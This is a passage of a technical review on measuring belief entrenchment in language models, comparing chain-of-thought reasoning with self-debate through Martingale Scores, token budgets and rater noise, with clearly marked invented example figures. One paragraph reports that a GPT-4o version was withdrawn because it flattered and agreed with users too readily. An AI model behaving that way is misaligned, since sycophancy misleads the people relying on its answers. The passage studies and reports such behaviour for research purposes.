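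Private notes let a debater plan before it speaks. If the belief rater reads only the speeches, it misses the reasoning in those notes, while it sees all of an ordinary chain of thought. To correct for this, the experimenter can forbid notes or give the single chain a private draft of the same length. Many newer models write hidden reasoning before every reply, so the token budget should include this reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for notes.

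### Matching the amount of text

Li et al. measure the cost of a debate by adding up the tokens in all its messages. This leaves out what the copies have to read, an omission that *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds in earlier methods of setting token budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as one debate, counting both reading and writing:

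*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of copies, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the reply's share of the tokens in one independent answer (prompt plus reply). The first term counts the calls to the model. The second counts the messages each copy reads from the others' previous round. If every copy instead rereads all messages from all earlier rounds, the second term becomes ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*.

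Suppose two copies debate for three rounds, with a prompt of 150 tokens and speeches of 150 tokens, so that *r* is ½. Their six speeches contain as much text as six independent chains of the same length. If each copy also reads its opponent's last speech, the debate takes as much compute as 6 + 4 × ½ = 8 chains. If each rereads the whole transcript, it takes as much as 6 + 12 × ½ = 12 chains. A judge's reading would add to either total.

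Matching written tokens makes sense for testing whether arguing beats an equal amount of solitary reasoning. Someone deciding which method to pay for should match total tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends choosing the measure before looking at the results, and gives a rule for budgets that don't match exactly. If a debate beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, the improvement can be attributed to the exchange. If it fails to beat a baseline that used no more resources, the experiment rules out a benefit from the exchange. A win over a baseline that used fewer resources is inconclusive, because the extra computation might explain it.

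The budget an experimenter requests may also differ from what the model uses. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single chain the whole budget for intermediate reasoning and divided the same budget evenly between two debaters. With Gemini 2.5, the single chain's visible reasoning stopped well short of the requested length, while systems that made several calls produced more visible reasoning. They therefore added a second version of the single chain, in which the model was told to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering.

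Testing more than one token budget also helps. In Tran and Kiela's averages across models and question sets, debate scored 37.0% and the single chain 29.0% with a budget of 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, debate scored 38.0% and the single chain 39.0%. The 100-token budget was too short for any useful reasoning, so an experiment that tested only that budget would have been misleading.

### What counts as a step

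He et al. report belief entrenchment per reasoning step. In a chain of thought, a step may be one or two sentences. If the rater treats each 150-word debate speech as a step, beliefs may seem to change more per step in debates simply because the rater reads more text between measurements.

Each speech in a self-debate argues for one side, so the probability of "yes" will usually rise after a speech for "yes" and fall after a speech for "no", whatever the prior was. A full round, with one speech from each side, is therefore a better unit of comparison than a single speech. The experimenter can compare each round with a stretch of the chain of thought that has the same number of tokens, and also report the change in probability over the whole run.

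### Baselines that isolate the exchange

Comparing the debate with a single chain of thought that is allowed the same total number of tokens shows whether debate achieves more than extra reasoning would. If the chain ends early, the experimenter can ask the model to continue, but should report this because the request itself may make the model reconsider its answer.

To control for the benefit of making more than one attempt, the experimenter can sample several independent chains and take a majority vote of their answers or the mean of their probabilities. A multi-agent debate needs no extra runs for this baseline, because the copies give their first answers before reading each other's. A two-sided debate does need separate runs, because its opening speeches defend assigned answers. This baseline often changes the result. In the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed, groups of models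 had 123 wins over a single answer, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the groups were compared with repeated samples.

Another baseline is a single chain of thought in which the model is told to make the best case for the opposite answer before concluding. If this changes beliefs the way a debate does, the benefit comes from considering the other side, and the second copy is unnecessary. He et al. used a similar "critical thinking" prompt. They told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be cautious about reinforcing its beliefs, but they didn't require a full case for the other answer.

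One-sided argument, in which a single copy defends an assigned answer, shows how far advocacy moves a reader when nobody objects. Running it once for each answer shows whether one case is much stronger. The experimenter can measure what replies add by comparing the reader's belief after the first round of a simultaneous debate, when the reader has seen two cases but no replies, with the reader's belief at the end. A control with two longer opening speeches and no later rounds would separate the effect of the replies from the effect of more text.

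### One forecasting question through both methods

Take an invented question: will a city's new tram line carry passengers before 1 July? The track is finished, test runs have begun and the operator has announced a June opening, but the line still lacks a safety certificate. In the single chain, the model works through these facts in steps of 50 tokens. In the debates, two copies give alternating speeches of 150 tokens, two for each side. The table shows an imaginary belief rater's probability of "yes" after each step or speech. **All the numbers are invented.**

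| Method | Prior | Belief after each step or speech | Total update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 300 tokens | 0.60 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.73, 0.74, 0.72, 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Debate, "yes" speaks first, 600 tokens | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.52, 0.60, 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Debate, "no" speaks first, 600 tokens | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.66, 0.56, 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Chain of thought, 600 tokens | 0.60 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.73, 0.74, 0.72, 0.75, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.67, 0.65, 0.64 | +0.04 |

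The last speaker in the debate has an advantage in this example. An experimenter who ran only the short chain and the debate that "yes" opened would find a gap of 0.27 between the two updates, and the chain would seem to strengthen the model's first guess while the debate would seem to reverse it. The debate's mean update over both speaking orders is −0.02, which reduces the gap to 0.17.

The debates also contain twice as much text as the short chain. With 600 tokens, the chain reaches the missing certificate, and its total update falls to +0.04. This narrows the gap between the methods to 0.06, which sampling variation alone could produce on a single question.

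The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. In the short chain, the belief moves by an average of 0.03 per step, ignoring direction. In the debate where the "yes" side spoke first, it moves by 0.12 per speech, almost four times as far. Per 100 tokens, the averages are 0.06 for the chain and 0.08 for the debate.

If the second speaker has an advantage, the rule for who opens determines how results are biased across questions. When "yes" always opens, beliefs will drift towards "no", whatever the prior. When the answer the model favours always opens, beliefs will move away from the prior, and debate will appear to correct entrenchment. Running every question in both orders prevents both biases.

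### Recognising a failed debate

A two-sided debate has failed if a speaker gives up its assigned answer. Searching the transcripts for phrases such as "my opponent is right" can miss some failures, because a speaker may nominally keep its answer while accepting every fact that supports the other side. The experimenter should therefore also read a sample of transcripts.

Repetition is another warning sign. If the second and third speeches only reword the first, the debate uses three rounds of tokens for one round of content. The experimenter can check whether each speech adds a fact, objection or answer that was not in the same speaker's earlier ones.

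A speaker may also ignore its opponent, which leaves the reader with two separate essays. Prasad and Nguyen guarded against this by making debaters quote the exact claim they were rebutting. If the speeches are simultaneous, this requirement applies only from the second round. A quotation isn't enough, because a speaker can quote a claim and then change the subject.

Dropping failed debates can bias the comparison. A copy is probably more likely to concede when its assigned answer is plainly wrong, so dropping debates that end in a concession would remove many of the easier questions from the debate results but not from the single-chain results. The experimenter should report how often each kind of failure occurred and give both methods' results twice, once for all the questions and once for only those where the debate didn't fail.

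## Measuring how beliefs move

To compare how a model's beliefs change in a chain of thought and in a debate, an experimenter needs to measure the probability the model gives an answer at several points in the text, then summarise the changes over many questions. Different ways of measuring these probabilities can give different results for the same model.

### Getting a probability from a model

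The most direct way to measure a model's beliefs is to use its own token probabilities. If a question has options A to D, the software can read the probability of each letter being the next token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice tests in *From Drift to Coherence* and got exact probabilities without sampling or a second model.

Token probabilities are often too confident. On a test with four options, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer 61% of the time but had a log loss of 5.49. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. Equal probabilities for all four options would have scored 1.39, so the model must often have given the right answer almost no probability. Token probabilities are even less useful after a chain of thought, because once the chain has stated a conclusion, the next token will almost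 always repeat it, however tentative the reasoning was.

The experimenter can instead ask the model to state a probability. This works for any question, but the result depends on how the experimenter asks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested this on stock market forecasts by calculating the largest guaranteed profit available from betting against a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a share a 0.7 chance of rising and a 0.5 chance of not rising. Someone who sells the model both bets at those prices collects 1.20 and pays out 1.00 whatever happens. The method of asking strongly affected how consistent the probabilities were, and models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. A model's stated beliefs may also differ from those it computes internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, models'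 internal belief updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than their stated updates.

He et al. used a model, usually GPT-4o, to rate beliefs. Their prompt lists the reasoning steps and asks the rater, "as an independent observer", for its own belief after each one. The first step is empty, so the first rating is the rater's belief before it reads any reasoning. If that rating is 0.3 and every sentence of the reasoning conveys a probability of 0.7, the ratings will rise even though the model that wrote the reasoning never changed its position. Asking what probability the text conveys, starting with the first written step, would better measure that model's expressed belief.

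Choices can also reveal beliefs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose which experiments to run next. A rater read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best experiment. The researchers made a second estimate from how often the model selected each one. The two estimates correlated at 0.76, which suggests that the rater picked up beliefs the models acted on. This check can't be used on a debater with an assigned side, because the debater has no choices to make.

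### Why a sound reasoner's updates average zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

In the tram example, suppose a reasoner gives the line a 0.6 chance of opening before 1 July and is about to find out whether the safety inspectors have booked their final visit. It expects a booking with probability 0.8 if the line will open in time and 0.3 if it won't, so the overall chance of a booking is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A booking would raise the belief to 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, and no booking would lower it to 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. Weighting each posterior by its chance gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the prior.

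The same holds for any numbers. When we multiply each posterior by the probability of the evidence that leads to it, the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels:

P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)
= P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(not *E* | *H*) × P(*H*)
= P(*H*)

The last step works because P(*E* | *H*) and P(not *E* | *H*) add up to 1. The result is called the martingale property. It means that the expected posterior equals the prior, so a reasoner that expects its belief to rise on average should already have raised it.

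The property concerns the average update, not how often the belief goes up. A belief of 0.9 could rise to 1 nine times out of ten and fall to 0 the other time. The direction of each update would be easy to guess, but the average update would still be zero. This is a reason to measure the size of updates as well as their direction. When He and colleagues tried predicting direction alone, their results looked random.

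Applying the property to a chain of thought requires an extra assumption, because the model receives no outside evidence as it reasons. An ideal reasoner would already have seen every implication of what it knew, so it wouldn't update at all. He and colleagues in effect treat each new consideration in the text as evidence. This is a reasonable standard, because a model that can predict which way its reasoning will move its belief could have adjusted that belief at the start.

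### Calculating the Martingale Score

To calculate the Martingale Score, let *b* be the prior on each question and Δ*b* the update (posterior minus prior). He and colleagues fit a straight line across all the questions,

Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *M* × *b* + *ε*,

where *β*₀ is the intercept, *ε* is the part of the update that the line doesn't explain, and the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. The least-squares formula for the slope is

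*M* = Σ(*b* − mean *b*)(Δ*b* − mean Δ*b*) / Σ(*b* − mean *b*)².

If the martingale property holds, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means that higher priors go with more positive updates, which He and colleagues interpret as belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

The table shows the calculation for two invented models that answer the same five questions. Both have a mean update of zero, so each product is the update multiplied by the prior's deviation from its mean of 0.5.

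| Prior | Distance from mean | Model A's update | Product | Model B's update | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.04 | 0.012 | +0.02 | −0.006 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.001 | −0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.02 | 0.002 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.02 | 0.006 | +0.01 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 | −0.001 |

The squared distances add up to 0.20. Model A therefore has *M* = 0.021 / 0.20 = 0.105, and model B has *M* = −0.001 / 0.20 = −0.005. Model A's low beliefs fell and its high beliefs rose, while model B's updates had almost no relation to its priors.

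Five questions are far too few for a real test. Model B's slope has a standard error of about 0.05, so these data can't rule out that it is as entrenched as model A. Steps from one chain resemble each other, so counting each step as a separate observation makes the sample look larger than it is. Resampling whole questions to estimate the uncertainty avoids this problem.

A small slope per step can add up to a large change. He et al. found an average slope of 0.037 per step for chain of thought on forecasting questions. If updates are zero at a belief of 0.5, each step multiplies the belief's distance from 0.5 by 1.037. After ten steps, a belief of 0.8 reaches 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.037¹⁰ ≈ 0.93, while a belief of 0.6 reaches only about 0.64. This calculation is a rough guide, because it would put the first belief above 1 by the fifteenth step.

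Scores per step are comparable only between runs that have similar steps and a similar number of them. For example, a chain of 20 steps with *M* = 0.02 strengthens beliefs about as much as a debate of four rounds with *M* = 0.10. An experimenter can avoid this problem by also calculating *M* from the first and last beliefs of each run.

### When the score is misleading

A model that only repeats its first guess has an update of zero on every question, so it scores zero, the same as a model that updates ideally. A model that adds 0.05 to every belief also scores zero, even though its updates are predictable. The intercept or the mean update would reveal this constant shift, but neither would distinguish the model that repeats its guess from the ideal one.

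Opposite biases can cancel in a pooled score. If a model becomes more confident in its political opinions and less confident in its forecasts, the score could be close to zero. Biases can also cancel within one set of questions. Suppose a model moves beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 away from 0.5 by 0.03, and beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 towards 0.5 by 0.015. All four updates are predictable, but the slope is exactly zero. Separate scores for each type of question would reveal the first kind of cancellation, and plotting the updates against the priors would reveal the second.

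Alternating speeches can give a debate a negative score, because each speech tends to undo the effect of the one before. For example, if the belief in a long debate keeps switching between 0.05 above and 0.05 below a fixed level, and those levels have a variance of 0.06 across questions, *M* is about −0.08 per speech, even though the belief has not changed overall. Measuring after full rounds removes most of this effect. In He and colleagues' debates, the updates formed two separate peaks, as they would if speeches moved the belief up and down in turn. Their debate scores may therefore be partly due to the format.

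The score describes a tendency over many questions, so it can't show whether a single update was justified. For that, researchers need tasks where they know how the evidence should change the model's belief. In the reasoning benchmark *DERELAB* (2026), each new statement is known to strengthen a conclusion, weaken it or make no difference. Researchers can then compare how well a model handles evidence that agrees with its current answer and evidence that contradicts it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models were close to Bayes' rule by default but discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger earlier signals. Such tasks can identify a bias more precisely than *M* can, but few real questions come with evidence of known strength.

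### Noise in the ratings

Random errors in the ratings push *M* down. If the rater sets the prior too high by chance, the next update will look too low, because the experimenter calculates it by subtracting that prior. If it sets the prior too low, the update will look too high. Either way, the error creates a negative relation between priors and updates. Akke and colleagues give the expected score for a rational agent as

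*M* = −*σ*² / (Var(*b*) + *σ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of the rating errors and Var(*b*) is the variance of the true beliefs. The formula also applies to a model that never updates. With a belief variance of 0.06 and an error variance of 0.006, its score is −0.006 / 0.066, or about −0.09. With the same noise, a model with a true slope of 0.10 would score zero.

Independent noise can distort a comparison between the two methods, even though it can't explain a positive score. Suppose chains and debates both have a true slope of 0.05 and a belief variance of 0.06, but debates are harder to rate. If the error variance is 0.001 for chains and 0.003 for debates, chains will score 0.03 and debates will score zero. Debate would then seem to eliminate entrenchment, but the difference in scores would come entirely from its less reliable ratings.

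Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the belief from one step earlier:

corrected *M* = Cov(Δ*bₜ*, *bₜ*₋₁) / Cov(*bₜ*, *bₜ*₋₁)

Here *bₜ* is the rated belief at step *t*, Δ*bₜ* is the change from *t* to *t* + 1, and Cov is the covariance. The error in the earlier rating doesn't enter the update, so it creates no false relation. In a test of the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with noise added to its beliefs, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was +0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

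The correction works only if the errors at different steps are independent. Their independence is doubtful when a rater fills in every step in one reply, as in He and colleagues' prompt, because a rater that is too optimistic at one step will probably be too optimistic at the next. This correlation weakens the downward bias.

The rater also sees the whole chain when it rates the beginning, which could bias *M* upwards. The prompt tells it to consider only the current and earlier steps, but the conclusion may still influence it. Suppose a model's true updates have a variance of 0.01 and are unrelated to its priors, which have a variance of 0.06. If each rated prior lies 20% of the way from the true prior to the final belief, *M* is about +0.03, nearly as high as the average for chain of thought on forecasting. Showing the rater the text one step at a time, in a separate call for each step,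 would prevent both this bias and much of the correlation between errors.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes another test, which it credits to Augenblick and Rabin. Movement is the squared change in *b*, the probability a reasoner assigns to "yes" on a yes-or-no question. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is highest when *b* is 0.5. If the reasoner follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so on average its beliefs should move a lot only if it ends up more certain.

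In the tram example, the belief of 0.6 starts with an uncertainty of 0.24. The belief then rises to 0.8 with probability 0.6 or falls to 0.3 with probability 0.4. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.18, a reduction of 0.06.

Excess movement is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, this simplifies to (1 − 2*b*) × Δ*b*, which is negative whenever a belief moves further towards the side it already favours. Excess movement is closely related to *M*, but it compares beliefs with 0.5 instead of the average prior. This helps when most priors are on the same side. If beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all rise by 0.05, *M* is zero, but the average excess movement is −0.02. Rating noise affects this test too, by pushing excess movement up.

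Akke and colleagues applied both tests, with corrections for noise, to the models that were choosing experiments. The models had negative Martingale Scores and positive excess movement, so they overreacted to new results instead of sticking to their first beliefs. These models received new data after every round, whereas He and colleagues' models received no new information while they reasoned. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the experiments with new data don't show whether current models still become entrenched in their first beliefs when they reason alone.

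### Earlier and related tests

Researchers tested language models for the martingale property before anyone applied it to chains of thought. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models random data and had them continue the series. One experiment started with 50 results like those of a biased coin. The martingale property requires a model's predictions to stay the same on average as it generates further results, because these contain no new information about the coin. Most of the models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, roughly met this standard over 25 further results, but more of them drifted over 100. GPT-4 already deviated in some of the shorter runs. Falck and colleagues called the drift "introspective hallucinations" because the models changed their predictions by querying themselves.

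Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers visible. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with a few independently sampled ones reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

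In both studies, the models produced more data or answers without explaining them. The drift in their predictions shows that a model's own output can change what it predicts without new information, but not that an argument would have the same effect.

### Why accuracy needs its own measure

Predictable updates aren't always harmful. The martingale property holds under the reasoner's own probabilities, but an experimenter averages over real outcomes. Suppose a model's first guesses are too cautious, so that the answer is "yes" 80% of the time when its belief in "yes" is 0.6, and only 20% of the time when its belief is 0.4. It then applies Bayes' rule correctly to evidence as informative as the inspectors' visit. When it starts at 0.6, the favourable evidence turns up in 70% of cases, not the 60% implied by its belief, so its belief rises to 0.65 on average. If the evidence on the other questions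 is just as informative in the opposite direction, beliefs of 0.4 fall to 0.35 on average.

These updates improve the forecasts, lowering the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.155, even though *M* = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 looks like extreme entrenchment. He and colleagues found that setups with larger absolute Martingale Scores tended to have worse Brier scores, but this tendency across experiments doesn't show whether a particular positive score reflects bias or a justified increase in confidence.

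A score near zero doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, starter answers made predictions more stable, but on a common-sense test the Brier score was worse with five starter answers (0.43) than with one (0.38). Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.25 for a yes-or-no guess.

When outcomes are known, the experimenter should calculate the Brier scores of both the priors and the posteriors. If *M* is positive, a worse score for the posteriors is good evidence of harmful entrenchment, while a better one suggests that the first guesses were not confident enough. Disputed opinions have no outcome to check, so *M* can show that a model tends to strengthen its first opinion but not whether that opinion deserved more confidence.

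## What the direct comparison of belief updating found

He et al. calculated Martingale Scores for six models, each reasoning in a chain of thought and in debates with a copy of itself. They concluded that debate reduces belief entrenchment. Their published scores support this for forecasting questions and, less clearly, for disputed opinions. For decisions about academic papers, however, the scores indicate more entrenchment in debates than in chains of thought.

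### How the comparison worked

The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each worked under three system prompts, which are general instructions that come before the question. With three sets of questions and two methods, this made 108 combinations, each covering more than 100 questions.

For the paper decisions, a model played an area chair of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and decided whether to accept a submission. The right answer was the conference's actual decision.

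One condition had no system prompt. In another, a critical-thinking prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong. In the third, a prompt that He and colleagues call "prior-conforming" told the model to argue only for its existing belief and not even hint at the opposite view. The third condition was partly a check on the measure, because an entrenchment score should rise when a model follows such an instruction.

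The paper describes the debates in less detail than the chains of thought. Its appendix prints the prompts for chain of thought and belief rating but has no text under the debate prompt's heading, so readers can't tell from the paper alone how many rounds the debates had, how long the speeches were, who opened, or whether the copies took turns. It is also unclear how debaters handled the prior-conforming prompt, which forbids any mention of the view that a debater has to rebut.

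### How far the belief ratings can be trusted

GPT-4o rated the beliefs in the main experiment. To check its ratings, He and colleagues had two people and three other models rate some of the same reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 with one person's and 0.72 with the other's, each based on fewer than 200 ratings of about 20 questions. They correlated at 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's, over almost 25,000 ratings, at 0.76 with GPT-4.1 mini's and at 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers concluded that rater bias was highly unlikely to explain their results.

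These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because the Martingale Score depends on how beliefs move. If raters agree on which questions probably have the answer "yes", their ratings will be highly correlated even if they disagree about which way a particular step moved the belief. Calculating the score separately from each rater's beliefs would have been a better check.

The raters could also all share a bias. The prompt asked for the rater's own belief after each step, so if raters tend to become surer of their first impression as they read, the score will include their entrenchment as well as the writer's. This matters most in the debates, where only the rater's belief can change.

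### The scores for each set of questions

The table gives the mean score for each method, weighting all combinations of model and system prompt equally. It also shows how many scores differed significantly from zero in either direction (p < 0.05).

| Questions | Chain of thought, mean score | Significant scores | Debate, mean score | Significant scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
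| Disputed opinions | +0.102 | 18 of 18 | +0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | +0.057 | 17 of 18 | +0.143 | 11 of 18 |
| All questions | +0.065 | 50 of 54 | +0.068 | 15 of 54 |

Chains of thought usually strengthened the first belief, with positive scores in 51 of 54 combinations. The mean score for disputed opinions was 0.102, so a prior that was 0.1 higher was followed by an update about 0.01 higher on average.

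The three negative scores all came from paper decisions under the prior-conforming prompt, the condition meant to produce the most entrenchment. DeepSeek V3 scored −0.149 and GPT-4o −0.086, both significantly below zero. He and colleagues don't explain the negative scores. Models told to argue in a single direction may have nearly always argued for the same verdict. If most chains ended close to "accept", for example, the lowest first beliefs would have risen the most, which gives a negative slope.

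The negative scores also affect the paper's averages. For chain of thought on paper decisions, He and colleagues report a mean of 0.086, but the scores in their table average 0.057. The higher figure matches the mean of the absolute values. A negative score does violate the martingale property, but in the opposite direction to entrenchment, so counting it as positive makes chains of thought look more entrenched than they were.

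For forecasting, debate had the lower score in 15 of the 18 matched pairs, and the three exceptions were all from DeepSeek R1. For disputed opinions, debate had the lower score in 10 of 18 pairs, and the result depended largely on the model. Under every prompt, DeepSeek V3, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout scored lower in debate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick scored higher. For paper decisions, debate had the lower score in only 5 of 18 pairs.

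The odd results under the prior-conforming prompt don't explain the gap between chain of thought and debate on paper decisions. Without that prompt, the mean is +0.087 for chain of thought and +0.144 for debate.

He and colleagues also ran a few tests on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. These tests used different prompts and covered only forecasting and disputed opinions. Debate scored higher in three of the four comparisons, though by just 0.001 in one of them. In the fourth, forecasting under the prior-conforming prompt, it scored much lower, at 0.017 against 0.080.

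### What the significance marks show

On forecasting, 15 of the 18 chain-of-thought scores were significant and none of the debate scores were. Debate may not have eliminated entrenchment, because a score can also miss significance when the estimate is imprecise. DeepSeek R1 with the critical-thinking prompt scored almost the same in chains of thought (+0.0119) and debates (+0.0121), but only the chain-of-thought score was significant.

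The significance marks show roughly how much less precise the debate scores were. With no system prompt, DeepSeek V3's forecasting score was +0.0335 in chains of thought, which was significant, and −0.0929 in debates, which was not. The standard error for debates must therefore have been more than 2.7 times as large. If beliefs and updates varied equally in both methods, there must have been over seven times as many observations from chains of thought as from debates. He and colleagues don't report the number of observations for each method, but a debate with a few long speeches would produce fewer than a chain with many short steps.

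All 15 significant debate scores were positive, and 11 of them came from paper decisions. Debate can therefore leave strong entrenchment in place, and the evidence for this is clear even with the less precise estimates.

### Why the combined analysis favours debate

The conclusion that debate reduces entrenchment comes from a pooled regression in the appendix, which combines the belief updates from all the conditions. He and colleagues fitted

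Δ*b* = *f*₁(*c*) × *b* + *f*₂(*c*) + *ε*,

where *c* records the question set, method, model and system prompt, and *f*₁ gives the Martingale Score for that combination. The function *f*₁ adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so the contribution from debate shows how much higher or lower the slope is when the other factors stay the same. The researchers found that debate lowered it.

The effect of debate seems to vary across the sets of questions. Compared with chain of thought, debate lowered the mean score by 0.047 on forecasting and 0.031 on disputed opinions, but raised it by 0.086 on paper decisions. A regression that adds the contributions assumes that debate has the same effect on every set, so its estimate is a weighted average of these three differences.

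The answer then depends on how the three sets are weighted. If they count equally, debate raises the score by about 0.003, which is practically nothing. If forecasting and disputed opinions each have 40% of the weight and paper decisions have 20%, debate lowers it by 0.014. As long as forecasting and disputed opinions have equal weight, debate lowers the score whenever paper decisions have less than about 31% of the weight. A pooled regression gives more weight to sets with more observations or more widely spread priors.

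This could reconcile the regression with the table, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to confirm it. The regression also seems to cover slightly different data, because the appendix discusses Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't in the main table.

A single average for debate does little to help someone choose a method. A forecaster would want the forecasting result, and someone using models to help review papers should be concerned that debate did worse on that task. Estimating a separate debate effect for each question set would have tested this difference directly.

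### Could the format of the debates explain the lower scores?

He et al. found that belief updates were generally smaller in debates than in chains of thought, and that the updates in debates had two separate peaks. They don't explain the peaks, which could come from speeches that pushed the reader's belief up and down in turn.

A simple model shows how far this alternation could lower the Martingale Score. Suppose the rated belief swings between *s* above and *s* below an underlying level, and that these levels have a variance of *V* across questions. If the levels themselves have a slope of *β*, the measured score in a long debate is approximately

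*M* = (*βV* − 2*s*²) / (*V* + *s*²).

Assuming a variance of 0.06, a slope of 0.037 (the mean for chains of thought on forecasting) gives a measured score of −0.010 (the mean for debates) when *s* is about 0.0375. At that value, each speech moves the belief by only 0.075. If the two peaks in the forecasting debates are at least that far from zero, the speaking format alone could account for the whole difference between the methods.

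The explanation doesn't work for paper decisions. Alternation lowers the score, so removing its effect would make debates about them look more entrenched. With the same swings and variance, their underlying slope would be about 0.19 instead of 0.143.

Researchers could test this explanation on the existing transcripts by fitting one line to the updates after "yes" speeches and another to those after "no" speeches. If every speech for one side adds roughly the same push, the push becomes part of that line's intercept and no longer affects the slope.

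Giving both sides equal space can also pull beliefs towards the middle. For example, if a reader moves a tenth of the way towards "yes" after each "yes" speech and a tenth of the way towards "no" after each "no" speech, then after one round a belief of 0.9 falls to about 0.82 and a belief of 0.1 rises to about 0.17. The score per round is −0.19, however good the arguments were. Such a reader isn't entrenched, but it would lose confidence even when that confidence was justified.

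Neither effect explains why debates about papers scored so high. The copy defending the model's preferred side may have argued better, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, since a paper's reviews offer it plenty of material. Or the rater's first beliefs may have been too cautious, and the debate correctly drew its attention to decisive comments in the reviews. The scores alone can't show whether the rater's confidence rose because of a persuasive bias or for good reason.

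### Which questions produced the most entrenchment

The paper is inconsistent about forecasting. In one version of the abstract, He and colleagues name forecasting, GPT-4o and chain of thought as examples of a subject, a model and a reasoning method more prone to entrenchment. They leave these examples out of the other version. In the appendix, however, they rank forecasting as the least prone of the three sets and paper decisions as the most.

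The table of scores agrees with the appendix. The mean scores across both methods are 0.013 for forecasting, 0.087 for disputed opinions and 0.100 for paper decisions. Paper decisions rank first only because of the debates, since disputed opinions scored highest in chains of thought alone. GPT-4o's mean was 0.070, close to the mean of 0.067 for all six models.

He and colleagues suggest that entrenchment is worse on questions of judgement than on questions of fact. They add that a given model under a given prompt always scored higher on disputed opinions than on forecasting, but this is true in only 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek R1's debates under the critical-thinking prompt. The pattern is worrying because disputed opinions have no outcome that could reveal the model's mistake.

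Three sets of questions are too few to establish a general rule, though. The sets also give the model different material, which could affect how its beliefs change. A paper decision comes with reviews that may contradict each other, whereas the disputed opinions were statements from people who held them strongly.

### DeepSeek R1 and the system prompts

DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, was the only model with significantly less entrenchment than the others in the pooled regression. On disputed opinions, its chains of thought scored between 0.050 and 0.053 under all three prompts, while the other models scored between 0.066 and 0.146. Its updates were also more likely than the other models' to move towards the correct answer.

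R1 didn't have this advantage everywhere. It had the two highest scores of any model in the forecasting debates. Without a system prompt, its chains of thought averaged 0.046 across the three question sets, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.047. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study models trained to reason this way.

A newer test, *DERELAB*, gives some support to the idea that longer reasoning can help a model take contrary evidence into account, though it did not include debates. It measured how models respond to evidence of known strength and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The bias was generally stronger when rules had exceptions and sources conflicted than in simpler problems about which properties a category passes on to its members. One of the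 apparent exceptions, a Gemma 4 model, seemed unbiased only because of the order of the questions.

The system prompts worked as intended on forecasting. In chains of thought, the mean score was 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. In the pooled regression, the prior-conforming prompt clearly increased entrenchment, while the critical-thinking prompt made no significant difference. He et al. suspect that training has already given models most of the benefit such a prompt could provide.

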